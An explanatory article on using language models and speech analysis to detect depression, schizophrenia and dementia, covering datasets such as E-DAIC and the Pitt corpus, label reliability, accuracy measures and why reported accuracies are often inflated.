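# Predicting psychiatric and neuropsychiatric conditions from language: accuracy and its limits

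## How a diagnosis is inferred from speech and writing

Predicting psychiatric and neuropsychiatric conditions from language means using a computer model to estimate whether a person has, or will develop, a condition such as depression, schizophrenia or dementia. The model analyzes what the person says or writes, and how they say it. The speech or text may come from a clinical interview, a one-minute description of a picture, a social media post or a conversation with a chatbot. Psychologists and psychiatrists began this work, and computer scientists now publish much of it.

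Psychiatric assessment has always relied on spoken or written language, and disorganised speech is at the core of schizophrenia, as Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research*. (NLP, natural language processing, is the analysis of language by computer.) Psychiatrists listen for talk that jumps from idea to idea, for a flat tone and for long pauses. Clinicians' ratings of the same patient can differ by 30 to 50 percent, according to Landon (2026) in *How AI can help with early schizophrenia diagnosis*. Depression can slow speech and lower its pitch. In Alzheimer's disease, memory for word meanings fails early, so speakers struggle to find words and use short, unspecific ones instead, as Yoorhee and Moya-Galé (2026) explain in *Beyond Individual Features*. *Declines in Connected Language Are Associated with Very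 Early Mild Cognitive Impairment* raises the possibility that extra pauses, fillers and repetitions are the first sign of this difficulty.

Researchers tried to measure such signs before the present models existed. In content analysis, human readers sorted passages into themes and counted them. Computers later did the counting, using word-count dictionaries. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), counts words from long lists compiled for categories such as sadness. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* notes that such counts miss structure and context, so "happy" counts as a happy word even after "not". Latent semantic analysis, described in *An examination of the language construct in NIMH's research domain criteria*, went further by learning what words mean from which words occur together in large bodies of text. Neural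 networks trained on far more text followed. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 123 publications on depression, 95 of them from 2020 or later.

The most famous early result came from the Nun Study, which followed 678 American nuns aged 75 to 102, some of whom had written autobiographies at about age 22. Snowdon and colleagues measured the idea density of those texts, roughly the number of ideas per ten words. Low density was associated with cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's damage in the brain some sixty years later, according to *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer’s disease from spontaneous speech in German*. It is hard to say what the autobiographies captured. *Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* treats idea density as a proxy for cognitive reserve, the brain's capacity to cope with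 damage. Idea density would then be a sign of resilience rather than of disease already under way.

### The recordings

Researchers on depression mostly use the same family of interviews, which Gratch, Artstein and colleagues introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014). Of the 129 results that Fisher and colleagues collected, 73 used these interviews. In the original subset, DAIC-WOZ ("WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz), participants talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen, while a person in another room controls what Ellie says. *DAIC-WOZ Database*, the download page of the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, lists 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes, with an average of 16.

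E-DAIC extends the set to 275 people and 73 hours. Software alone ran Ellie in the added sessions, according to the manual, USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*. Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight depressive symptoms from 0 to 3 each. A total of 10 or more out of 24 usually counts as depressed. The label, meaning the record that a study treats as the truth, is therefore self-reported rather than a clinician's diagnosis. Papers also differ on how many participants count as depressed. The figures in *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) add up to 66, while the results in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) imply 86.

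The Pitt corpus has long been the standard dataset for dementia. A University of Pittsburgh research programme recorded it in yearly visits between 1983 and 1988. TalkBank, the online archive that hosts it, lists 208 participants with dementia, 104 controls and 85 with no known diagnosis. The dementia and control groups both described the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of a kitchen where several things are going wrong. The examiner says, "Tell me everything you see going on in this picture", and the English recordings in *Language Impairment in Alzheimer’s Disease* last about 71 seconds on average. The archive has other tasks, such as retelling a story, for the dementia group only, so the two groups can be compared only on the picture description.

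*SpeechDETECT* reports that a consensus panel diagnosed these participants after medical, neurological and psychiatric examinations. But the two groups differ in age and schooling as well as dementia. In the 552 picture descriptions from 292 people that Yoorhee and Moya-Galé analysed, the speakers with dementia were on average 71 years old and the controls 64, and the controls had about a year and a half more schooling. *Temporal Integration of Text Transcripts and Acoustic Features for Alzheimer's Diagnosis* describes a later subset, ADReSS, that matches the groups for age and gender.

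### From interview to score

The system that Ishikawa and Duke built starts with the sound file of an E-DAIC interview. The corpus comes with a transcript of only the participant's side, so they ran a speech recogniser over the audio again and used a second program to tell the two voices apart. The output is a list of utterances, each with a speaker, a start time and an end time.

Transcription choices limit what a model can detect later. Stein and colleagues, who studied psychosis, had their recordings transcribed by hand and removed every "um" and "uh". Yoorhee and Moya-Galé counted those fillers as a possible sign of dementia.

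Researchers next turn the transcript and the sound into numbers called features. The simplest is the number of words. In the Russian recordings of Stein and colleagues, people with psychosis spoke about 93 words per task and healthy controls about 184. Other word-level features include the share of words in an emotional category and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Many such measures depend partly on how much a person says. For example, a longer text repeats more of its words, so its type-token ratio tends to be lower whatever the speaker's vocabulary. Syntactic features, such as the mean length of an utterance or the share of pronouns, describe grammar.

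Coherence takes more machinery. A language model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $S_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$ and the text has $N$ sentences, a common measure is the average similarity between neighbours:

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos(S_i, S_{i+1})$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A speaker who keeps to the subject should score higher than one who drifts. Some researchers use the minimum cosine instead of the average, which picks out the largest jump between subjects.

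Researchers measure features of the voice from the audio, and one widely used set, eGeMAPS, has 88 measures of pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. Neural networks trained on speech can also convert the audio into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, though no one can say in plain terms what each number represents.

The same trade-off affects text. Sentence length is easy to interpret, while an embedding is hard to interpret but captures more of what the person said. Depression researchers have largely accepted this opacity. Fisher and colleagues counted 48 results that used features from transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and 16 that used dictionary categories. Ishikawa and Duke's system converts each turn of the participant's speech into 1,792 numbers from two embedding models, plus four that record the length of the turn and of the gap before it.

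A classifier then turns the features into a score. Logistic regression, one of the plainest, multiplies each feature $x$ by a weight $w$, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights and the constant $b$ until the scores fit the labels of people whose condition is on record. Ishikawa and Duke fitted a recurrent neural network to labels in the same way, though it reads the turns in order and has far more weights. Finally, anyone who scores above a threshold counts as depressed.

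### Asking a language model directly

A large language model trained on general text can skip most of these steps. Ishikawa and Duke gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the transcript of the whole conversation. They told it to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate the eight PHQ-8 answers and their total, and return a probability of depression. They did not train it on any E-DAIC labels, so whatever information about depression it used came from its general training and their instructions.

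A classifier trained on labelled cases learns only the pattern that separates the labelled groups, and E-DAIC has fewer than 300 people to learn it from. It can pick up regularities that no textbook lists, including some that come from the recordings rather than the illness. The language model avoids that danger, but its scores are not calibrated to the people being assessed. The threshold that worked best was about 0.15 rather than 0.5, so the model's "probability" was useful for ranking people but misleading if taken literally.

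### Detection, severity and forecasting

Most studies attempt detection, which means inferring a condition that a person has now. In the review by Fisher and colleagues, 100 of the 129 results were yes-or-no decisions of this kind. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* describes a typical case from another field, in which Voppel and colleagues used speech to distinguish 94 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders from 73 healthy controls. Accuracy was 81 percent using the sound of the speech, 80 percent using its meaning and 85 percent using both.

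Severity scoring estimates how ill a person is. Entrants in the 2019 competition for which E-DAIC was released had to predict each participant's PHQ-8 total. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier systems had a root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight, of just under 5 points. The PHQ-8 is a 24-point scale, and its bands for mild, moderate and severe depression are each 5 points wide, so a typical error could move someone into the next band.

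The organisers ranked entries by a stricter measure, the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only when the predicted scores equal the true ones. A model that gives everyone the average score gets 0, even if its errors are small.

Forecasting means predicting whether a person will later develop a condition, so researchers must wait after collecting the language sample to learn who develops it. *Emotional tone in clinical high risk for psychosis* cites work that applied latent semantic analysis to the free speech of people at clinical high risk, a state of mild or brief psychotic symptoms, and predicted who would develop a psychotic disorder. The Nun Study is another example, with a wait of six decades.

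### Training and testing

A flexible classifier can fit the people it trained on almost perfectly by memorising details specific to them, so it has to be judged on new people. Researchers therefore fit the model on a training set, choose between versions of it on a development set and measure the final version on a test set. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) reports fixed splits of 163 training, 56 development and 56 test participants for E-DAIC, and 107, 35 and 47 for DAIC-WOZ. In the 2019 competition, the organisers kept the test labels secret and allowed each team five attempts. They also drew the E-DAIC test set entirely from interviews run by software, while the training set includes interviews run by software and by a person, so the mix of interviewers changes between training and test.

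With 56 people in a test set, each person's result changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. In the five-fold version, researchers split the participants into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, then rotate until every group has served as the test. Ishikawa and Duke left out one person at a time, so they trained 275 times, each time on the other 274 people. All the material from one person has to stay on the same side of the split, which is easy to get wrong in the Pitt corpus because many speakers return year after year.

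Fisher and colleagues did not require separate validation for language models that had not been trained on the dataset. Researchers still have to choose a threshold for turning such a model's output into a diagnosis. Ishikawa and Duke chose a new threshold in each round using the 274 other participants, and it stayed between 0.13 and 0.17.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a study tests a model on 100 people with depression and 100 healthy people. The model correctly flags 80 of the people with depression and misses 20. It correctly clears 80 of the healthy people and wrongly flags 20. Nearly every measure in the literature can be calculated from these four counts. The last column shows the same measures for the language model tested on E-DAIC. That model flagged 58 of the 86 participants with depression and 51 of the 189 others.

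| Measure | Definition | Invented study | Language model on E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of people with the condition whom the model flags | 80/100 = 0.80 | 58/86 = 0.67 |
| Specificity | share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag | 80/100 = 0.80 | 138/189 = 0.73 |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | 160/200 = 0.80 | 196/275 = 0.71 |
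| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | share of flagged people who have the condition | 80/100 = 0.80 | 58/109 = 0.53 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | plain average of F1 for the two groups | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Weighted F1 | average of F1 for the two groups, weighted by their size | 0.80 | 0.72 |

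In the invented study every measure is 0.80 because the groups are equal in size and the model does equally well on both. In real data the measures differ. Only about three in ten of the E-DAIC participants in the last column were depressed, and nearly half of the people the model flagged were not. Positive predictive value depends on this base rate, the share of people tested who have the condition, and it falls as the condition gets rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The choice of average also matters, since the same decisions give an F1 of 0.59, 0.69 or 0.72 depending on which version a paper reports.

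All of these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the model flag more depressed people, but also more healthy ones. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, and guessing would give 0.5. The invented study contains 10,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.80 would mean that the depressed person had the higher score in 8,000 of them. The AUC cannot be calculated from the four counts, because they record only which side of the threshold each person fell on.

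AUC and F1 can rank the same models differently. On E-DAIC, Ishikawa and Duke measured an AUC of 0.825 for the language model alone and 0.647 for the classifier they trained on the participants' words. Some of that gap may arise because the language model also read Ellie's questions. When they added the language model's score to the classifier as a feature, the combined model had a higher macro-F1 than the language model alone (0.723 versus 0.686) but a lower AUC (0.768 versus 0.825).

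## What counts as having the condition

Sensitivity, specificity and the other measures compare a model's output with a label. When the label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error and one that matches the wrong label as correct.

Researchers decide who to label as having a condition in very different ways. The studies that Fisher and colleagues tabulated used psychiatrists' diagnoses, codes from hospital records and at least six questionnaires. In one of these studies, by Antoniou and colleagues, the label was the problem that clients of a text-based counselling service named before their first session. The table below is ordered from the most direct evidence of a condition to the least.

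| Label | Where it comes from | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structured diagnostic interview | A trained interviewer works through the criteria for each condition | Depends on what the person notices and admits, and a second interview can give a different answer |
| Clinician's diagnosis | An ordinary consultation | Clinicians ask different questions and weigh symptoms differently |
| Billing or register code | The medical record | Misses people whom no clinician assessed, and may be vague or out of date |
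| Questionnaire cutoff | People rate their own symptoms | Counts distress that has other causes, and splits people with nearly equal scores |
| Self-declared diagnosis online | A post such as "I was diagnosed with depression" | Nobody checks the claim, and people who keep quiet can end up in the healthy group |
| Forum membership | Posts in a forum about the condition | Includes relatives and people who only suspect they have it |
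| Annotators' reading | People or software judge the posts themselves | Records how ill the text sounds |

The order is rough. A questionnaire from today can be better evidence of current depression than a code from three years ago.

### Interviews and clinicians

The usual research standard is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), named after the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It takes 45 to 90 minutes, according to *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)*. That is roughly three to six times as long as an average E-DAIC interview, and the time required explains much of the appeal of labels that are quicker to collect.

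The SCID is semi-structured, so the interviewer can add questions and use clinical judgment. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script word for word. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, note that following a script may make the result more repeatable but less valid as a diagnosis of major depression.

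Researchers usually measure agreement between two diagnoses with kappa, which corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the two agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Even the reliability of standardised interviews varies a good deal between disorders. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers assessed 60 people twice, about nine days apart. Agreement between the two assessments, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

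*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known figures on diagnostic agreement between clinicians in ordinary practice. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The trials included patients with several conditions or an unclear presentation, whom previous trials had often excluded.

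| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.76 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Major neurocognitive disorder | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |

Agreement between clinicians is among the lowest for major depression, one of the conditions language models are most often used to predict. Some of the disagreement may arise because patients' symptoms changed between interviews, or because patients told the second clinician something they had not told the first.

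Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, removed those causes by giving written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. This is 0.48 on a scale that works like kappa. Psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than trainees, and years of experience made no significant difference.

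In the depression case, 88 percent of the doctors gave the expected diagnosis, compared with 37, 43 and 54 percent in the three schizophrenia cases. In the first of those three, more doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder than schizophrenia. Doctors seem able to recognise textbook depression from a written case, and the trouble in the field trials seems to have come from mixed cases and from what patients happened to say in each interview. However, one written case is weak evidence for this.

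Other studies report better agreement. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, combined 93 of them and found average kappas from 0.60 for PTSD to 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, with 0.70 for psychotic disorders. For schizophrenia alone, *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* reports a kappa of 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials and 0.87 in trials of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, and attributes the gap to study design. In *The Italian ICD-11 field trial*, for example, pairs of clinicians rated patients jointly and reached 0.85. Joint rating prevents patients from giving each clinician a different account.

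Models trained on medical records depend on how well ordinary diagnoses match those from research interviews. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023) compared the two for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair*. Agreement averaged a kappa of 0.41, with individual results from 0.12 to 0.66. The researchers warn that if clinicians' errors are systematic, models trained on records will have unreliable targets and will not generalize to other regions.

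Diagnostic codes lose more information. *The Swedish bipolar collection (SWEBIC)* checked diagnoses in a Swedish bipolar register against patients' medical records. The records supported about 80 percent of the entries for bipolar I disorder but only about 10 percent of those for unspecified bipolar disorder. A missing code is also weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the condition. In a study included in the review by Fisher and colleagues, De Hond and colleagues predicted depression codes from cancer patients' emails to their care teams. Only 127 of the 4,070 patients had such a code, but some of the others may have been depressed without any clinician recording it.

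### Questionnaire cutoffs

The PHQ-9 covers the nine symptoms in the DSM criteria for depression, and the PHQ-8 leaves out the question on suicidal thoughts. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a large meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues, in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against semi-structured interviews. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* gives slightly higher figures for that comparison, but a sensitivity of 0.67 to 0.75 against fully structured interviews. The questionnaire's measured error rate therefore depends on which type of interview researchers use as the reference standard.

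A questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 can still produce poor labels. If 100 of 1,000 people are depressed according to the interview, the questionnaire correctly identifies 85 of them but also labels 135 of the other 900 as depressed. It therefore puts the rate of depression at 22 percent instead of 10, and most of the people it labels depressed are not. Psychiatric News reports that researchers who compared the PHQ-9 with diagnostic interviews expected other screening questionnaires to exaggerate prevalence in a similar way.

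In E-DAIC, the PHQ-8 is the only evidence of depression. According to *SIGMA* (2026), the organisers recruited civilians and veterans through online advertisements and flyers, without selecting them by diagnosis, and had them fill in the PHQ-8 before the interview.

### Why E-DAIC has 66 or 86 depressed participants

The data files for E-DAIC contain both a PHQ-8 score and a yes-or-no label for depression. *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (Ali, Fouda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 participants have a score of 10 or more but are labeled "negative". Researchers therefore count 66 depressed participants if they use the labels and 86 if they apply the cutoff of 10 to the scores.

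The scores confirm the larger number. Ali and colleagues counted 43 participants in the moderate band, 33 in the moderately severe band and 10 in the severe band, a total of 86. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) lists the same 20 errors, though it mistakenly swaps the totals and reports 189 people as depressed. The error has persisted despite these corrections. Jouaiti and Ma and *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) both define depression as a score of at least 10 but report 66 cases.

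Most of the errors probably arose when the set was extended. Fifteen of the 20 participants have numbers in the 300s and 400s, as in the original DAIC-WOZ interviews. Yet *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024), which lists faults in the original set, mentions only one such error, for participant 409.

A model that reproduced every PHQ-8 decision would have an accuracy of only 0.93 and a positive predictive value of only 0.77 against the faulty column, because it would disagree with that column on 20 of the 275 people. Two teams could also test the same model on the same interviews and publish different figures because they used different columns.

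Different cutoff scores cause smaller discrepancies of the same kind. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024) notes that the DAIC-WOZ documentation defines depression as a score above 9, while at least one later study required a score above 10. People who scored exactly 10 are therefore classified as depressed under the first cutoff but not the second.

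### Changing the scale

Ishikawa and Duke tested a depression classifier on 62 people in PDCH, a set of Chinese clinical consultations with scores on the Hamilton scale, which a clinician fills in. They tried three cutoffs for depression on the same people. Macro-F1 was 0.127 at a cutoff of 8, 0.361 at 17 and 0.446 at 24, so the model appears to get better as the definition gets stricter.

All three accuracy figures are what a model would get if it flagged nobody and 53, 27 and 12 of the 62 people counted as depressed. As the cutoff for depression rises, more people count as healthy, so a model that calls everyone healthy is right more often. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the model's threshold, fell from 0.564 to 0.422.

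To combine datasets, researchers can convert scores from one scale to another, usually with a table that matches them on average. The conversion may work for group averages but still mislabel individuals. Someone who plays down their symptoms may get a low PHQ-9 score but a high Hamilton score from a clinician who notices this, and no table can predict the second score from the first. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, avoided mixing scales in their review by accepting only clinical diagnoses and the PHQ-9. They argued that other questionnaires suit different populations and differ in sensitivity.

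### What label error does to accuracy

Suppose the labels are right with probability $q$ and the model is right with probability $a$. In a yes-or-no task, the model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If a model is right about 90% of people ($a = 0.90$) and the labels are right about 85% ($q = 0.85$, the figure for the PHQ-9 against semi-structured interviews), the model's measured accuracy is $0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78$. A perfect model would score 0.85.

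Independence is a strong assumption, however. Among 1,000 people, these labels are wrong about 150 and the model about 100. If the errors are independent, the model and the label will be wrong together about 15 people. Let $s$ be the share of people about whom both are wrong. Then, whether or not the errors are independent,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a + q - 1 + 2s$$

In this example, measured accuracy is $0.75 + 2s$, where $s$ is the share of people whom both the model and the labels classify wrongly. If all 100 of the model's errors fall on people with wrong labels, $s$ is 0.10 and measured accuracy is 0.95, higher than the model's true accuracy of 0.90. A model that copied the labels would score 1.00 but classify only 85 percent of people correctly. When a study reports an accuracy above the plausible reliability of its labels, a likely reason is that the model and the labels share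 errors.

A model can share errors with the labels used to test it. A person who hides their distress on a questionnaire may also hide it in the interview that follows, so the label and the model both miss it. A model can also learn the mistakes of the people who labeled its training data. The disagreements in the study by Boberg and colleagues followed regular patterns. If doctors at one hospital tend to misdiagnose schizophrenia as obsessive-compulsive disorder, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to do the same, and tests at that hospital will count those misdiagnoses as correct.

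Comparisons between types of label are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that the predictions of models trained on clinicians' diagnoses were more strongly associated with their labels ($r = 0.688$) than those of models trained on self-report scales ($r = 0.500$). More accurate labels would produce such a difference, but so would samples with more severely ill patients, or clinicians who based the diagnosis on the same conversation that the model analysed. The comparison included only 15 models.

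### Circular labels

A label is circular when it comes from the same text the model analyses. Suppose annotators read a person's posts and mark them as depressed if the posts sound hopeless. A model trained on those posts will learn to spot hopeless language and will often agree with the annotators. But both will miss a depressed person who writes only about football and flag a healthy person who posts sad song lyrics. The accuracy figure measures how well the model imitates the annotators, and it would be the same even if none of the people they marked had depression.

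Labels from keyword rules and sentiment software are circular in the same way. Zhang and colleagues call these weak labels and point out that keywords can ignore context, while sentiment tools may confuse sadness with clinical depression. They also class self-declared diagnoses as weak, although these are only partly circular. Researchers can delete the post that announces the diagnosis, but the remaining posts still come from someone willing to discuss their mental health in public, and a model may detect that willingness instead of the illness. Labels based on forum membership have a similar flaw because the forum also determines what people post about.

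In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019), Ernala and colleagues trained models on three common online proxies for a schizophrenia diagnosis. The models did well on data labeled the same way but poorly on actual patients. The researchers blamed the poor results on biased samples and uncertainty about what the proxies measured.

Later reviewers have responded by restricting which studies they accept. Fisher and colleagues excluded every study that relied only on social media text, because of circular labelling and because people may change how much they post when they become depressed, which distorts the sample. Zhang and colleagues instead selected studies by how participants were labelled, so they could include a study of social media posts if its participants had a clinical diagnosis or a PHQ-9 score. This rule addresses circularity more directly,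 because a questionnaire that a user fills in separately does not come from the user's posts, but it does not correct the sample if people post less when depressed.

### Dementia and the disease behind it

Major neurocognitive disorder, the DSM-5 term that covers dementia, had the highest kappa in the table of field trial results. Clinicians can agree that someone's memory and daily functioning have declined. But Alzheimer's disease is one cause of that decline, in which the proteins amyloid and tau build up in the brain. Strokes can also cause dementia, and some older people have amyloid in the brain without dementia. Two clinicians can therefore agree that a patient has Alzheimer's disease and both be wrong. Regier and colleagues illustrate this kind of mistake with fever, which doctors can measure reliably without knowing what illness caused it.

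Doctors examined the Pitt participants in the 1980s, before scans could detect amyloid in living patients. A model trained on their diagnoses learns to recognise dementia that clinicians attributed to Alzheimer's disease. Researchers who want to detect the disease itself need labels from scans or spinal fluid, as in the German study of spontaneous speech. Labels for early decline are less reliable even as descriptions of symptoms. Agreement between clinicians on mild neurocognitive disorder, measured by kappa, was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles.

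### Diagnoses as conventions

Psychiatrists have no equivalent of the amyloid scan for depression or schizophrenia. Committees write and revise the diagnostic criteria, so one could argue that a "wrong" label only departs from a convention. The standard for acceptable diagnostic agreement has also changed. Boberg and colleagues recall that in the 1970s Spitzer and Fleiss regarded only kappas above 0.7 as satisfactory, whereas 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" in the DSM-5 trials. Boberg and colleagues describe their own reference diagnoses as informed points of comparison, not the definitive truth. Some of the pressure to look beyond the diagnostic categories came from within psychiatry. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, the DSM-5 trials emphasised biological research not confined to current diagnostic boundaries.

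The formula is still useful under this objection, but $q$ becomes the rate at which an easily obtained label matches a more careful one. That rate is worth knowing if doctors use the more careful label to decide on treatment.

A common alternative to predicting diagnoses is to predict symptom scores. A cutoff of 10 on the PHQ-8 puts scores of 9 and 10 in different groups, but scores of 10 and 24 in the same one. In E-DAIC, 110 of the 275 participants scored between 5 and 14, so a small change in answers could reverse the label for many people. When a model predicts the score instead, predicting 9 for someone who scored 10 counts as only a small error. Scoring symptoms separately also makes it possible to measure low mood or disorganised speech in people with different diagnoses.

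Symptom scores are better targets for most of this research, but a total score doesn't show which symptoms a person has. Someone who gives the highest rating to problems with sleep, energy, appetite and concentration scores 12 on the PHQ-8, which counts as depressed. Yet the DSM criteria for major depression require low mood or loss of interest, and this person has reported neither. Predicting the eight answers separately would preserve that information. It would not help with people who misjudge their own state, and Rocha Neto and colleagues note that patients with mania or psychosis can lack insight into theirs. A clinician has to rate these patients' symptoms, and agreement between clinicians on each rating then needs checking too.

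## Why reported accuracy is often too high

Even with perfect labels, a study can report a higher accuracy than its model will reach with new people. Four causes account for much of the problem: groups of very unequal size, small samples from which researchers pick the best result, leakage of test data into training, and shortcuts in the recordings.

### Rare conditions

When a condition is rare, a model can be right about almost everyone without finding anybody who has it. If $\pi$ is the base rate,

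$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

At a base rate of 3 percent, accuracy is almost the same as specificity, because missing every case lowers accuracy by only three percentage points.

de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, studied 16,159 patients who were starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy. They left out anyone with a depression diagnosis in the previous year and tried to forecast who would get one within a month of starting treatment. Only 437 patients, or 2.7 percent, did.

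In one model, a language model scored each patient's emails to the care team for signs of depression, and a logistic regression converted the scores into a risk. Another model used only the medical record, including age, sex, emergency visits and any history of mental health treatment. The table compares both with a rule that predicts no diagnosis for everyone, on a test set of 5,387 patients, of whom 156 received a diagnosis. Each model flagged patients whose predicted risk was above 3 percent.

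| | Patients flagged | Cases found | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 of 156 | 0.971 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Emails | 289 | 20 of 156 | 0.925 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Medical record | 1,417 | 98 of 156 | 0.744 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Ranking the three methods by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order, with the rule that finds nobody first and the only model with a reasonable AUC last. Adding the email scores to the medical record left the AUC at 0.74, so the emails did not measurably improve prediction. One likely reason is that three quarters of the patients had sent no email in the month before treatment, so the model had no text from them to analyze.

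The review by Fisher and colleagues makes the study look better because it mistakenly repeats the email model's accuracy, 0.925, as its precision (positive predictive value). The same row gives a recall of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.091, which imply a precision of about 0.07. The counts in the original study confirm the lower figure, since 20 of the 289 flagged patients received a diagnosis. A reader of the review would think that more than nine in ten flagged patients were later diagnosed with depression, when the true figure was one in 14. The review's entry covers only the 4,070 patients who had sent emails, and answering "no" for all of them would also be right 97 percent of the time.

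*Artificial Intelligence, speech and language processing approaches to monitoring Alzheimer's Disease* (2020) found that 18 of the studies it reviewed, or 35 percent, reported only accuracy even though their groups were unequal in size. *The Illusion of Detection* (Sha, Qualter and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 25 studies that detected depression from the voice. In one of them, by Chlasta and colleagues, the model had an accuracy of 0.78 but a sensitivity of 0.14, so it missed six out of seven people with depression. Fisher and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 0.80 across studies, but a pooled balanced accuracy of only 0.71. Some of that gap may arise because only 16 studies reported enough to calculate balanced accuracy, compared with 43 for accuracy.

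Researchers can easily fix this by reporting the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, from which readers can calculate the other measures. They can also report the score a model would get by giving the same answer for everyone. Sha and colleagues used Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A model that gives the same answer for everyone scores 0 on this measure, however rare the condition.

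Models that predict severity scores also need to be compared with guessing the average. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, reviewed models that predict PHQ-8 scores in DAIC-WOZ. Guessing the average score for everybody gave a mean absolute error of 5.15 points on their test set. The few published models that met their standards of documentation had test errors from 3.66 to 5.42. The comparison is rough because the studies split the data differently, but a published error of around 5 points is no evidence that a model has learned anything. Only 4 of the 66 studies they assessed reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a model explains, which would have made this obvious.

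### Small samples and picking the winner

Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, found that larger dementia studies tended to report lower accuracy, even though a model that learns from more people should do at least as well. They gathered 77 studies from three earlier reviews and extracted 59 classifiers that separated healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease or another cognitive impairment. Reported accuracy fell by 0.04 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of sample size. If the logarithm is natural, as it is by default in most statistics software, their equation predicts an accuracy of about 0.86 for an Alzheimer's study with 50 participants and 0.77 for one with 500.

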